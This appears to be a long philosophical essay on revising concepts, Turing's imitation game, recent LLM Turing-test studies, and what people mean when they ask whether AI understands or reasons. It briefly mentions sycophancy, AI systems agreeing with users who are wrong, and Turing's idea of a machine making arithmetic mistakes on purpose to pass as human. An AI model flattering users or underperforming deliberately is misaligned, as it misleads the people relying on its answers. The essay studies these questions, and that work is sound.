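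If "planet" had always referred to the bodies that dominate their orbits, astronomers could have discovered in the same way that Pluto had never been one. But ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets and left out the Earth, so it is hard to believe that the word referred to one group of objects from the start. The solar system also contains more than one group that might deserve the name, including the bodies that have cleared their orbits and the bodies massive enough to be round, a group that includes Pluto and Eris. The vote on Pluto's status therefore makes more sense as a decision about which group should get the name than as a way to find out what a planet is.

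Haslanger draws on Laura and François Schroeter, who list what we would have to consider in deciding what water is, including the samples we point to, its look and taste, its boiling point, its uses in farming and washing, its place in religious rituals and its chemical structure. A chemist who says that water is H₂O might be using the word in a technical sense, so her statement doesn't automatically settle what everyone else was talking about. In most cases, the considerations on the list agree well enough for us to say that people were asking about one thing, but for "planet" they conflict.

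Cappelen also thinks that factors outside our heads fix what words refer to, but he adds that nobody can survey all of these factors or knows exactly how they combine. They include forgotten events in which people introduced a word, as well as billions of later uses. So even if a question was about a particular thing, it may be impossible to show which thing.

Cappelen also gives an example in which learning what a word refers to would not satisfy the person asking. If a god who knew the meaning of every word told us that "torture" does not cover waterboarding, this would be extremely unlikely to end the debate over whether waterboarding is torture. Cappelen suggests that the people in that debate may be arguing about what the word should cover. I would add that they may be arguing about how we should treat the practice. A fact about what the word refers to settles neither question.

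### Changing the subject on purpose

The theories discussed so far treat a change of topic as a failure. In *Verbal disputes and topic continuity*, Knoll (2020, in print 2025) proposes that conceptual engineers should aim to change topics for the better. On this view, astronomers did not need to show that they were still discussing the old question about Pluto, because they had found a better one that was worth the risk of some confusion. McPherson and Plunkett likewise allow that a change of topic can be desirable. For example, if contempt is part of a slur's meaning, the people it targets may want to reclaim the word partly to get rid of its old topic.

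Koch goes further and advises conceptual engineers to stop worrying about topics. He separates three questions that get conflated in discussions of topics: whether a revision is justified, whether the revised concept should keep the old word, and whether it is still the same concept. He argues that no account of topics answers any of them. With "planet", we could discuss whether astronomers needed a new classification and whether they should have coined a new term, without asking whether the topic had changed.

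This is good advice for someone designing a concept, but it is less help to someone waiting for an answer. A revision can be justified, and can sensibly keep the old word, without answering her question. Knoll's proposal has the same limit. A better question may deserve more attention than hers, but she still needs to know that it is a different question.

Keeping the old word makes a change in meaning harder to notice. Two people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may be using the word in different senses and have nothing to disagree about. Knoll argues that theories of topic continuity make such verbal disputes easier to overlook. If both people accept a theory on which they are discussing the same topic, they have less reason to check what each of them means.

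The simplest remedy would be a new word for every new meaning. David Chalmers has suggested something similar for philosophy, using subscripts to distinguish "freedom₁" from "freedom₂". Cappelen objects that words have effects of their own. Many supporters of same-sex marriage would have rejected a law that gave couples all the rights of marriage under an invented name. A familiar word also connects a discussion with earlier ones that readers might otherwise never find. These are good reasons for keeping a word, but an author who keeps it should still say that its meaning has changed.

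Rachel Sterken, another contributor to the volume by Burgess and colleagues, defends a bolder strategy. She imagines a reformer, Amanda, who uses "woman" in something like Haslanger's sense and tells a friend, "We need to get rid of women." Amanda means that we should end a form of subordination, and her friend is horrified. Sterken admits that this is risky and may mislead people, but argues that the shock can make listeners reflect on the word and eventually grasp the new meaning. The strategy depends on the shock. The public noticed the new definition of "planet" because it excluded Pluto. If it had kept all nine planets, few people outside astronomy would have known that the meaning had changed.

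### Four checks on a revised concept

These theories disagree about what a topic is, but they suggest four checks for anyone who receives an answer in revised terms.

1. Is the question about a concept or about a thing? This check comes from the view that the world fixes what our words refer to. One way to apply it is to imagine knowing every fact about the thing itself. Someone who knew all about Pluto would know how long its year is, but might still wonder whether to call it a planet, so that question is at least partly about the concept.

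2. What does the asker need the answer for? McPherson and Plunkett supply this check by letting people's interests decide how much continuity is enough. A pupil with an exam tomorrow needs the number that the examiners will accept. Someone who has found an old textbook that lists nine planets may want to know whether its author was careless, and "there are eight" would mislead them.

3. Does the new concept support that use? Here the function-based views are the source, though the function has to be the one that matters to the asker. The 2006 definition works well for an astronomer who studies how large bodies shape the orbits around them. A geologist who compares round, icy worlds would do better with a concept that depends on roundness alone.

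4. Was the replacement announced, or did the old word stay in place unmarked? Knoll's warning about verbal disputes and Sterken's defence of disruption both lead to this check. Astronomers announced their definition, and the news reached far beyond astronomy, so anyone who hears that Pluto is not a planet can ask which sense the speaker has in mind. Without an announcement, the asker has no reason to make the other three checks, because she doesn't know that there are two concepts to compare.

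## Did Turing answer "Can machines think?" or replace it?

Like the astronomers who redefined "planet", the British mathematician Alan Turing announced what he was doing when he took up the question of whether machines can think. In the opening paragraph of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered starting with definitions of "machine" and "think" that reflect ordinary use. He decided that the question would then have to be settled by a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He said he would instead replace it with another question, "closely related to it" and put in "relatively unambiguous words".

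This dismissal of ordinary use is too quick. A poll on whether machines think collects people's answers, whereas Strawson's kind of description concerns how people apply the word, such as what leads us to say that a student thought about a problem and didn't just guess. People could agree about that and still disagree about machines. Turing also didn't clarify the old concept before replacing it, a step that Carnap, writing in the same year, asked of every explicator.

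### The imitation game

Turing's new question is about a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead, for example by saying he has long hair. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. Most commentators take the machine's task to be passing for a human being, though a few think Turing wanted it to pass for a woman.

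Turing chose this game partly because typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine doesn't lose for lacking human skin. Another reason was that questions and answers can cover almost any subject, and his examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The contestant takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, since Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

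Turing compared the imitation game with an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine about its sonnet, starting with whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine agrees that it would scan but says nobody wants to be compared to one. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call its answers an easy trick. The teacher who wants to know whether a model understands proofs might well question it in the same way.

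Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because people would disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate. He then answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. In Pinder's terms, this looks more like a partial explication than a full one, because the old concept stays in use alongside the new one.

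### Definition, evidence or response

Many readers have taken the game as an operational definition of thinking. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the psychologist Robert French, who put it as "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent", and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who also called it an operational definition. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, pointed out that this reading makes the test infallible, so it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passes is really intelligent.

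Turing's paper does not support the strict reading. He considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because it does something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well. So he allowed that a machine could fail the test and still think, which a definition of thinking as passing would rule out. He was more direct in a 1952 radio discussion, in a remark found by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Turing said that he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

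The philosopher James Moor proposed that passing the Turing test is evidence of thinking. In *An analysis of the Turing test* (1976), he denied that Turing was giving a definition, and he later defended the test as an inductive one. If a machine passed a rigorous version, we would have good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent, and we could withdraw the inference if it did badly later. Moor's view also deals with Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table. The machine could pass, but anyone who discovered the table could conclude that it wasn't thinking.

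Proudfoot objects that Moor's reading leaves out what Turing said about the nature of intelligence. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. The report describes an early version of the game, in which a poor chess player plays against either another person or someone following a program worked out on paper, and may find it hard to tell which.

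In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot compares intelligence with beauty or colour, which some philosophers define partly by how observers respond. On her account, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game played in the actual world. The real-world requirement excludes Block's machine, because nobody could build it. Like Turing, Proudfoot treats success in the game as sufficient for thinking, not necessary. Her reading explains why the game has a hidden human rival and a machine that tries to deceive. If Turing had wanted to measure the machine's abilities, he could have set it problems.

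Other scholars think Turing used "emotional" to warn against prejudice in judgements about machines. The wording of the 1948 report is consistent with both views. But Proudfoot's reading has a further difficulty, because the interrogator says which contestant she thinks is human, not which one appears intelligent. Whether those two judgements coincide depends on how people play.

Turing's remark that the original question is meaningless does not fit easily with either Moor's reading or Proudfoot's. If the question were meaningless, passing the test could not be evidence that a machine thinks, and an interrogator's response could not help determine whether it does. Turing may have meant only that the question is hopeless until someone supplies a criterion.

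### What happened when people played it

For their main test of recent models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

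Some of the models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the interrogators, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
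|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time, so a score near 50% could mean either that the machine was convincing or that the judges were careless. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could spot a weak machine. In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the actual human more often than chance would predict. In a later run where every game had to last 15 minutes, GPT-5 scored 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

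Whether a machine passed depends partly on the pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the human after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular people, points out that this was a forecast and not his criterion. The organisers of a contest on the sixtieth anniversary of his death used it as the criterion anyway, and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. By that standard, GPT-4.5 with basic instructions also passes, although interrogators identified the human in nearly two-thirds of its games.

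Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, used Turing's original comparison. They ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman and 37 in which GPT-4-Turbo imitated a person, all without a time limit. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of the games with the man, but in only one of the games with the machine. They concluded that claims that machines have passed the test are premature, and suggested that short time limits might explain the earlier results.

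The time limit is unlikely to be the main explanation, since longer games in their own data were not more accurate. Their model was also older than those that had passed, and they had told it to answer in formal language but with frequent grammatical mistakes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had no time limit either, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which is less common in training data than English. They had the model write its own instructions instead of writing a persona themselves. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

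With so few judges, the Finnish study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, and it had no weak opponent like ELIZA. Its more informative result is that judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, and did somewhat better when they considered memories, feelings and tastes.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a contestant was human. This counts against Proudfoot's reading, since an interrogator who picks the contestant who knows less is not picking the one who appears more intelligent.

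### A pass that settled little

The five-minute results first appeared as a preprint in 2025, and responses came before the final paper was published. In October, a London meeting to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, which included philosophers, psychologists and historians, agreed that it was time to retire the test, according to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. The same month, *Nature* ran an article whose summary, reposted by Scapin (2025) in *AI language models killed the Turing test*, concedes that chatbots now ace the game but adds that "imitation never equalled intelligence".

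Others disputed whether the test had been passed. A reader of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted a pass under stricter conditions before anyone claimed one. Temtsin and colleagues write that several studies claim a pass and infer that models can "think". Jones and Bergen, at least, did not infer this. They concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that what it shows about intelligence should be weighed with other evidence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures".

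Some people take a pass as a sign of thinking, but these responses all leave the original question open. Rethinking what the test measures would make no sense if thinking were defined as passing it. Whatever Turing intended, the researchers treated the game much as Moor did, as evidence open to reinterpretation once they saw how machines won.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters* (2025) defends Turing against these critics, arguing that he rightly replaced a vague, metaphysical question with one that scientists could test. The post describes the new question as whether a machine can convince most of us that it can think, but that is a different test from Turing's. Someone might decide that a chatbot thinks while knowing that it is a chatbot, and an interrogator who mistook ELIZA for a rude human had not concluded that a machine can think.

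### Was it a good replacement?

The imitation game meets Carnap's requirement of exactness fairly well. The basic procedure is clear, but Turing didn't specify how long to play, who should judge or what instructions the machine may have, and the results depend on all three. The game does better on simplicity, since most people can understand it in a minute.

Similarity is much harder to defend. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in 36% of games with basic instructions and in 73% when it was also told to play a shy young person, but hardly anyone would say that those instructions gave it the ability to think. If passing is only a sufficient condition for thinking, the model might have had the ability all along, but that defence isn't available if passing is the definition of thinking. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although it can write a program or summarise a book and ELIZA can't do either.

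Carnap also required fruitfulness, and the game's record on this is mixed. It inspired decades of work on AI, but by fruitfulness Carnap meant usefulness in stating general laws. A pass is a good reason to expect that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short conversation, which matters to anyone worried about fraud. It is much weaker evidence of how well the machine would play chess or mark proofs, because few interrogators asked about such things.

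Turing fully meets one of the four checks for a revised concept, since he announces the change. Whether he meets the others depends on who is asking. Jefferson wanted to know whether a machine feels anything, which is a question about the machine as much as about the word "think", and the game was not designed to settle it. The philosopher John Searle later raised a similar doubt about understanding in his Chinese room thought experiment. For the teacher, an oral examination on proofs would be far more useful than five minutes of small talk, if the examiner knew some mathematics. Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, but his argument about oral examinations allows examiners who know the subject.

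### Speaking of thinking machines

Turing's second forecast offers a way to defend the replacement. He believed that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". If so, the difference between the old question and the new one might disappear on its own. Perhaps people will come to set aside their doubts about a machine that can hold any conversation, as they learned to trust a thermometer over their own sense of warmth.

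*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) similarly argues that "the Turing definition" gains acceptance whenever a machine automates a task that would require intelligence in a person. Because human intelligence has no widely accepted definition, the paper predicts that people will end up judging machines by the tasks they can perform.

Part of Turing's forecast has come true, though later than he expected. People casually say that a chatbot is thinking while it prepares an answer, and some companies display the word "thinking" on the screen. Few would object to that, just as few would object to saying that a chess computer is thinking about its move. But anyone who seriously claims that the chatbot really thinks can still expect disagreement.

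Turing predicted that the use of words and educated opinion would change so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But word use and opinion can change separately. If people learned more about what thinking is and found that machines do it, they would have answered the question Turing posed in 1950. If they only began to use "think" more widely, they would agree that machines think without having answered it. Proudfoot doubts that Turing even hoped to change how people talk, given his contempt for settling the matter by a poll.

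People trust the thermometer over their skin because of the laws it led to, but the imitation game has given them no comparable reason to dismiss their doubts that a machine that passes it is thinking. In the 1952 discussion, Turing expected people who saw a machine succeed to say they wouldn't call it thinking. He took this as a sign that they find any mechanical method "rather base" once they know how it works. That may be true of some people, but someone who reads that GPT-4.5 did twice as well in the game after it was told to use slang has a better reason to deny that it thinks.

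## What do people want to know when they ask whether an AI understands or reasons?

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think without first clarifying what people meant by it. When Carnap clarified "probability", he found that two schools had been defining two different concepts, and "understand" and "reason" may cover even more concepts. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, remarked that uses of "understanding" vary so much that it is "hard to identify the state that has been ignored" by philosophers.

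Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that people who disagree about whether AI systems understand often agree on most of the facts but differ over what understanding requires. They may also want to know different things. People use "understand" and "reason" to ask at least four questions about AI systems, and answering one does not always answer the others.

### Will it cope with cases nobody has checked?

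Suppose a law firm is deciding whether to let an AI system draft its contracts. The partners have read thirty drafts and found them good, but they still ask whether the system understands contract law, because they can't check every future draft as closely and some clients will want unusual contracts. A teacher who wonders whether a model would notice a mistake in an unusual proof has the same kind of worry.

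*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of philosophical and psychological work on the subject, describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements for certain times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But for 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer.

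LOOK-UP is the better choice for someone who needs only the times in the table, and EQUATION is probably better for anyone else, despite its lower score. So the partners need to know how closely the thirty drafts resemble future work. They could change one fact in a request, such as the country where the client does business, and see whether the right clauses change with it.

As with IQ tests, passing an exam designed for people is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed the American bar exam, but Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that a model's score doesn't reflect experience of legal work and might not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people.

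### Does it get its answers in the right way?

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes to get 1/4. Her answer is right, but a teacher wouldn't say she understands fractions. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. Teachers ask to see the working partly because it helps them predict how a pupil will do next time. They also want pupils to learn to reason, so they would object to the trick even if it always worked.

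The word "reason" seems more closely tied to method than "understand" does. Someone who guesses the murderer's name on page ten of a detective novel may be right, but hasn't reasoned their way to the answer.

Block's imagined machine converses well, but its method is only to look up replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length, say an hour. When you type a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When you reply, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. If you only want to know whether the machine can keep up an hour's conversation on any subject, the answer is yes. But Block denied that it was intelligent, because it works out nothing for itself.

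Nobody could list that many conversations, so a real system that handles a great variety of new ones must be doing something other than looking them up. Good performance is therefore better evidence about method than Block's example suggests. But the system may still use a method we wouldn't expect. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. The model gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but when the researchers used its answers to reconstruct a map, they found invented roads and streets running diagonally across the grid. A passenger on an ordinary trip might not care about these errors, but one who needs a way around a closed road has reason to worry.

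Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more encouraging experiment, in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They found that the model came to represent the state of the board internally, and that these representations helped produce its predictions. The second finding matters because, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out, we might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if his brain encodes it but he often misapplies it.

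### Do its words mean anything, and does it feel anything?

A widowed patient talks to a therapy chatbot every night. It tells her that it understands how lonely the evenings are, and she asks her doctor whether it really does. She may want to know whether it would notice if she were in danger, which is a question about how well it copes with new cases. She may also want to know whether the words mean anything to the chatbot, or whether it feels anything when it produces them.

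Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is about meaning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the book specifies, and passes it back. The instructions are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

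Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare the man in the room with LOOK-UP, but Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including one whose steps match what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain. Block's machine fails because it uses the wrong method, whereas Searle would say that even the right method gives symbols no meaning if it consists only of following rules for handling them.

A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply can say that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system now in his head understands Chinese. The example may not prove Searle's conclusion, but it shows that someone can accept that the answers are good and still sensibly ask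 whether anything in the room understands them.

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott (2022) complains that Searle leaves it unclear what would allow us to say that a system *does* understand. Trott also notes that if a system trained only on text by definition cannot understand language, then any test of understanding it passes must be a bad test. No result could then count in the system's favour, just as no result can count against a strict operational definition.

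Some philosophers hold that a word refers to strawberries because its use traces back, through other speakers, to actual strawberries. A language model might meet this condition, since its use of "strawberry" traces back to texts by people who have eaten them. Some think this is enough for the model's word to refer, while others also require senses or an intention to communicate. On views like these, whether a system understands depends on its history as well as its present replies. Chen, Grimm and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a second, very similar Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same state. If we say that it understands only the first Alex, we are relying on its history.

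Experience is harder still to assess, because there is no widely accepted way to measure it. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, not that she can't define it. The doctor could tell the widow in the same sense that the chatbot has never lost anyone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, where they can generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but lack the body and stable internal state that would support humanlike, experiential understanding. The widow may care more about the second point. Trott reasonably asks researchers to keep language understanding separate from sentience, but the widow's question may well be about both.

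### Who is to blame for a mistake?

If a nurse gave a patient ten times the right dose of a drug, a court would want to know whether she understood the instructions, because she is less to blame if she misread a badly written chart than if she understood it and was careless.

Suppose an AI system set the dose instead, and a lawyer asks whether it understood the chart. An engineer might be able to show that it would have read any similar chart correctly. But the court can't discipline the system, so it has to decide whether to hold the hospital, the manufacturer or whoever approved the dose responsible. The court would need to know what the manufacturer had tested, what it told the hospital, and whose job it was to check. Two people could agree completely about the system's abilities, method and inner life and still disagree about who should pay.

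Teachers face a similar problem when they mark work. A pupil may hand in a correct proof that a chatbot wrote, but the marks are meant to reflect what she understands herself.

### Four scientists and one system

The answers to these questions can support different conclusions. In their review, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. The first points to its excellent benchmark performance, the second to findings about its internal workings, the third to its training and contact with the world, and the fourth to whether it can feel anxious. Chen, Grimm and colleagues argue that the four will talk past one another until they say what they take understanding to be, and whether their evidence is a sign of understanding or constitutes it.

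They add that the scientists should specify which system they mean. A model might do badly alone but well with internet access or with a person writing careful instructions. A hospital that always has a pharmacist check the doses needs to know how well the system and the pharmacist perform together.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues don't pick one account of understanding. They suggest that performance may matter most when the system is a tool, and that its internal workings may matter most when researchers want to learn about intelligence from it. For a therapist or a companion, its history and any experience it has plausibly matter more. This is close to Carnap's view that we should judge an explicatum by its purpose. But listing the accounts doesn't settle which one should guide a decision. A health authority considering a system that prescribes drugs for anxiety might reasonably ignore whether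 the system can feel anxious, even if some patients would care.

### What "understands" is for

A likely reason people use one word for such different questions is that the answers usually go together in humans. A colleague who can explain an unusual contract has normally thought about it, means what she says and can take responsibility for her advice.

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, first proposes a purpose that the concept of understanding serves in our lives, then works out what a concept with that purpose would be like, and compares the result with how people use the word. Hannon contrasts this method with explication, in which a concept is judged by its purpose in a theory.

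Hannon proposes that we say people understand why something happened in order to identify them as good explainers. By contrast, we typically say people know something in order to identify them as reliable informants. If you ask a passer-by the way to Yankee Stadium, you need her to be right, but you don't need her to explain why the stadium is there.

A possible counterexample is a presidential candidate who memorises a paragraph on greenhouse gases without knowing what they are. He can give a correct explanation of climate change, but he doesn't understand it. Hannon replies that the candidate isn't a good *explainer*. A good explainer can usually tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, put them in other words, answer related questions, and say what would have happened if things had been different.

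Large language models can do much of this, which is a reason to say they understand some things. It is less clear whether they do it reliably. Chen, Grimm and colleagues mention sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A system that explains the seasons correctly, and then accepts a pupil's confident claim that the Earth is closer to the Sun in every country's summer, is not a good explainer. The partners in the law firm could check for this by defending a bad clause and seeing whether the system gives in.

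In another of Hannon's cases, Barney saw someone spill milk on the floor but can't speak or write. Hannon says that Barney still understands why the milk is there, because he can explain it to himself. A chatbot can explain the spill to us but may be unable to explain anything to itself. If understanding requires being able to explain things to oneself, then usefulness to other people isn't enough. Hannon's account covers only human understanding, and only understanding *why*, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot understands. It also fits the widow poorly, since she isn't looking for an explanation.

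### When people say that someone understands

Some experimental evidence supports the link between understanding and expertise. In *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015), 99 American adults read about Edward, a student who gradually learns why the dinosaurs died out. At first he has no idea, then he learns that an asteroid was responsible but can't say how, then he learns about the debris that blocked the sunlight, and finally he can give a complete explanation. After each stage, half the participants rated whether he *knew* why the dinosaurs died out, and the other half rated whether he *understood* why. Both ratings rose as he learned more, but once he had learned about the asteroid, the ratings for understanding were lower than those for knowledge.

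In another experiment, 65 people read about eight characters who each make an "X" appear on a computer screen by accident. The characters range from someone who knows almost nothing about computers to a leading expert. Participants rated how well each character knew why the "X" appeared, how well the character understood why, and whether the character would be a good person to consult about a technical computer problem. On average, the ratings for consulting had a correlation of 0.74 with those for understanding and 0.68 with those for knowledge, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the question was only how to make an "X" appear, the two correlations were equal, at about 0.86.

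These results fit Hannon's account, but the differences are modest. Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't establish what a word is for. Over four experiments they excluded 349 people and kept 353, partly because many answered questions about the reading incorrectly, so the participants were unusually careful readers. More importantly, every character was a person, so the experiments don't show whether people would also withhold "understands" from a chatbot that couldn't elaborate, or whether people who say a chatbot understands would trust its advice on related problems. The experiments also didn't test the word "reasons".

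### How people describe AI systems

Surveys about AI systems cover more of the vocabulary, though less carefully. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated, from 1 to 7, how far large language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen, Kim and colleagues grouped the capacities by patterns in the ratings. The average rating was 4.60 for a group they called cognitive, 1.75 for an emotional group and 1.12 for a physiological group.

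"Reasoning about things" fell into the cognitive group, along with doing computations and remembering things. "Having thoughts" and "holding beliefs" fell into the emotional group, along with being self-aware. So when these people said that a language model reasons, they may have meant something closer to calculating than to having thoughts, and their answer may not help much if someone wants to know whether the model thinks.

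The ratings also depended on what people had just watched. About a quarter of the participants saw a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as companions. On average, they rated the cognitive capacities at 5.00, compared with 4.47 among everyone else, and the emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. This is compatible with the low emotional ratings, since a person who chooses 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is also attributing some degree of experience. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, adds that when two people say in the same words that a chatbot is conscious, one may believe it while the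 other is only pretending, much as we pretend with a character in a game.

Polls about thinking have a similar problem. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,110 American adults, in which 33% said that AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better than people and 28% thought it was worse. About half said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and about half said the same of Joe Biden. Each party's supporters were more likely to say this of the other party's politician, so some respondents were probably judging the politician more than AI.

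Respondents may not have the same systems in mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked American adults what technology they first think of as AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction.

People seem to distinguish between kinds of trust, and simply asking whether they trust AI would miss this. In a survey of 1,099 American adults that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

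None of these surveys asked people what they wanted to know when they asked whether an AI system understands or reasons. The four questions therefore rest on examples and philosophers' arguments, and a survey might turn up others or show that some hardly matter to most people. A pollster could ask people what they would do differently if they learned that the system didn't understand or reason. The law firm might go on checking every contract, but the widow might stop talking to the chatbot, even if its advice was good.

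## Do benchmarks of "understanding" tell people what they want to know?

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an article that made fun of several bad habits in his field, which he admitted to having himself. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, describes one of them. Programmers gave parts of their programs names like "understand", after what they hoped the program would do, and the name could then lull them into believing that the program did it.

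Benchmark builders face the same temptation. Two of the best-known benchmarks for language models have "understanding" in their names. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. According to Chen and colleagues, the leaderboard for SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, purports to compare systems by their "ability to understand and reason about texts".

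One way to apply McDermott's warning is to replace a benchmark's name with a neutral one. If MMLU were called Exam 34, we would read a score of 90% as showing that a model picks the right option nine times in ten on questions like those in the exam. We might still conclude that the model understands law or physics, but we would notice that this is a further step that needs justification.

### The rise and fall of the Winograd schemas

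In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would improve on Turing's. The machine would only have to work out what a pronoun refers to in each question, without deceiving anyone. Levesque named the questions Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences decades earlier.

Suppose someone says a tree fell through their roof and they now have to get it removed. "It" obviously refers to the tree. If we change "removed" to "repaired", "it" refers to the roof. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains why this looked like a good test of understanding. The two sentences differ by one word, so presumably only a model that knows something about trees and roofs could get both right.

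By about 2020, language models answered roughly nine in ten of the original schemas correctly, and researchers largely stopped treating them as a test of understanding. One reason was that the sentences contain statistical clues. People write far more often about repairing a roof than about repairing a tree, so a model that has learned which words often appear together could choose "roof" without working out what had fallen on what.

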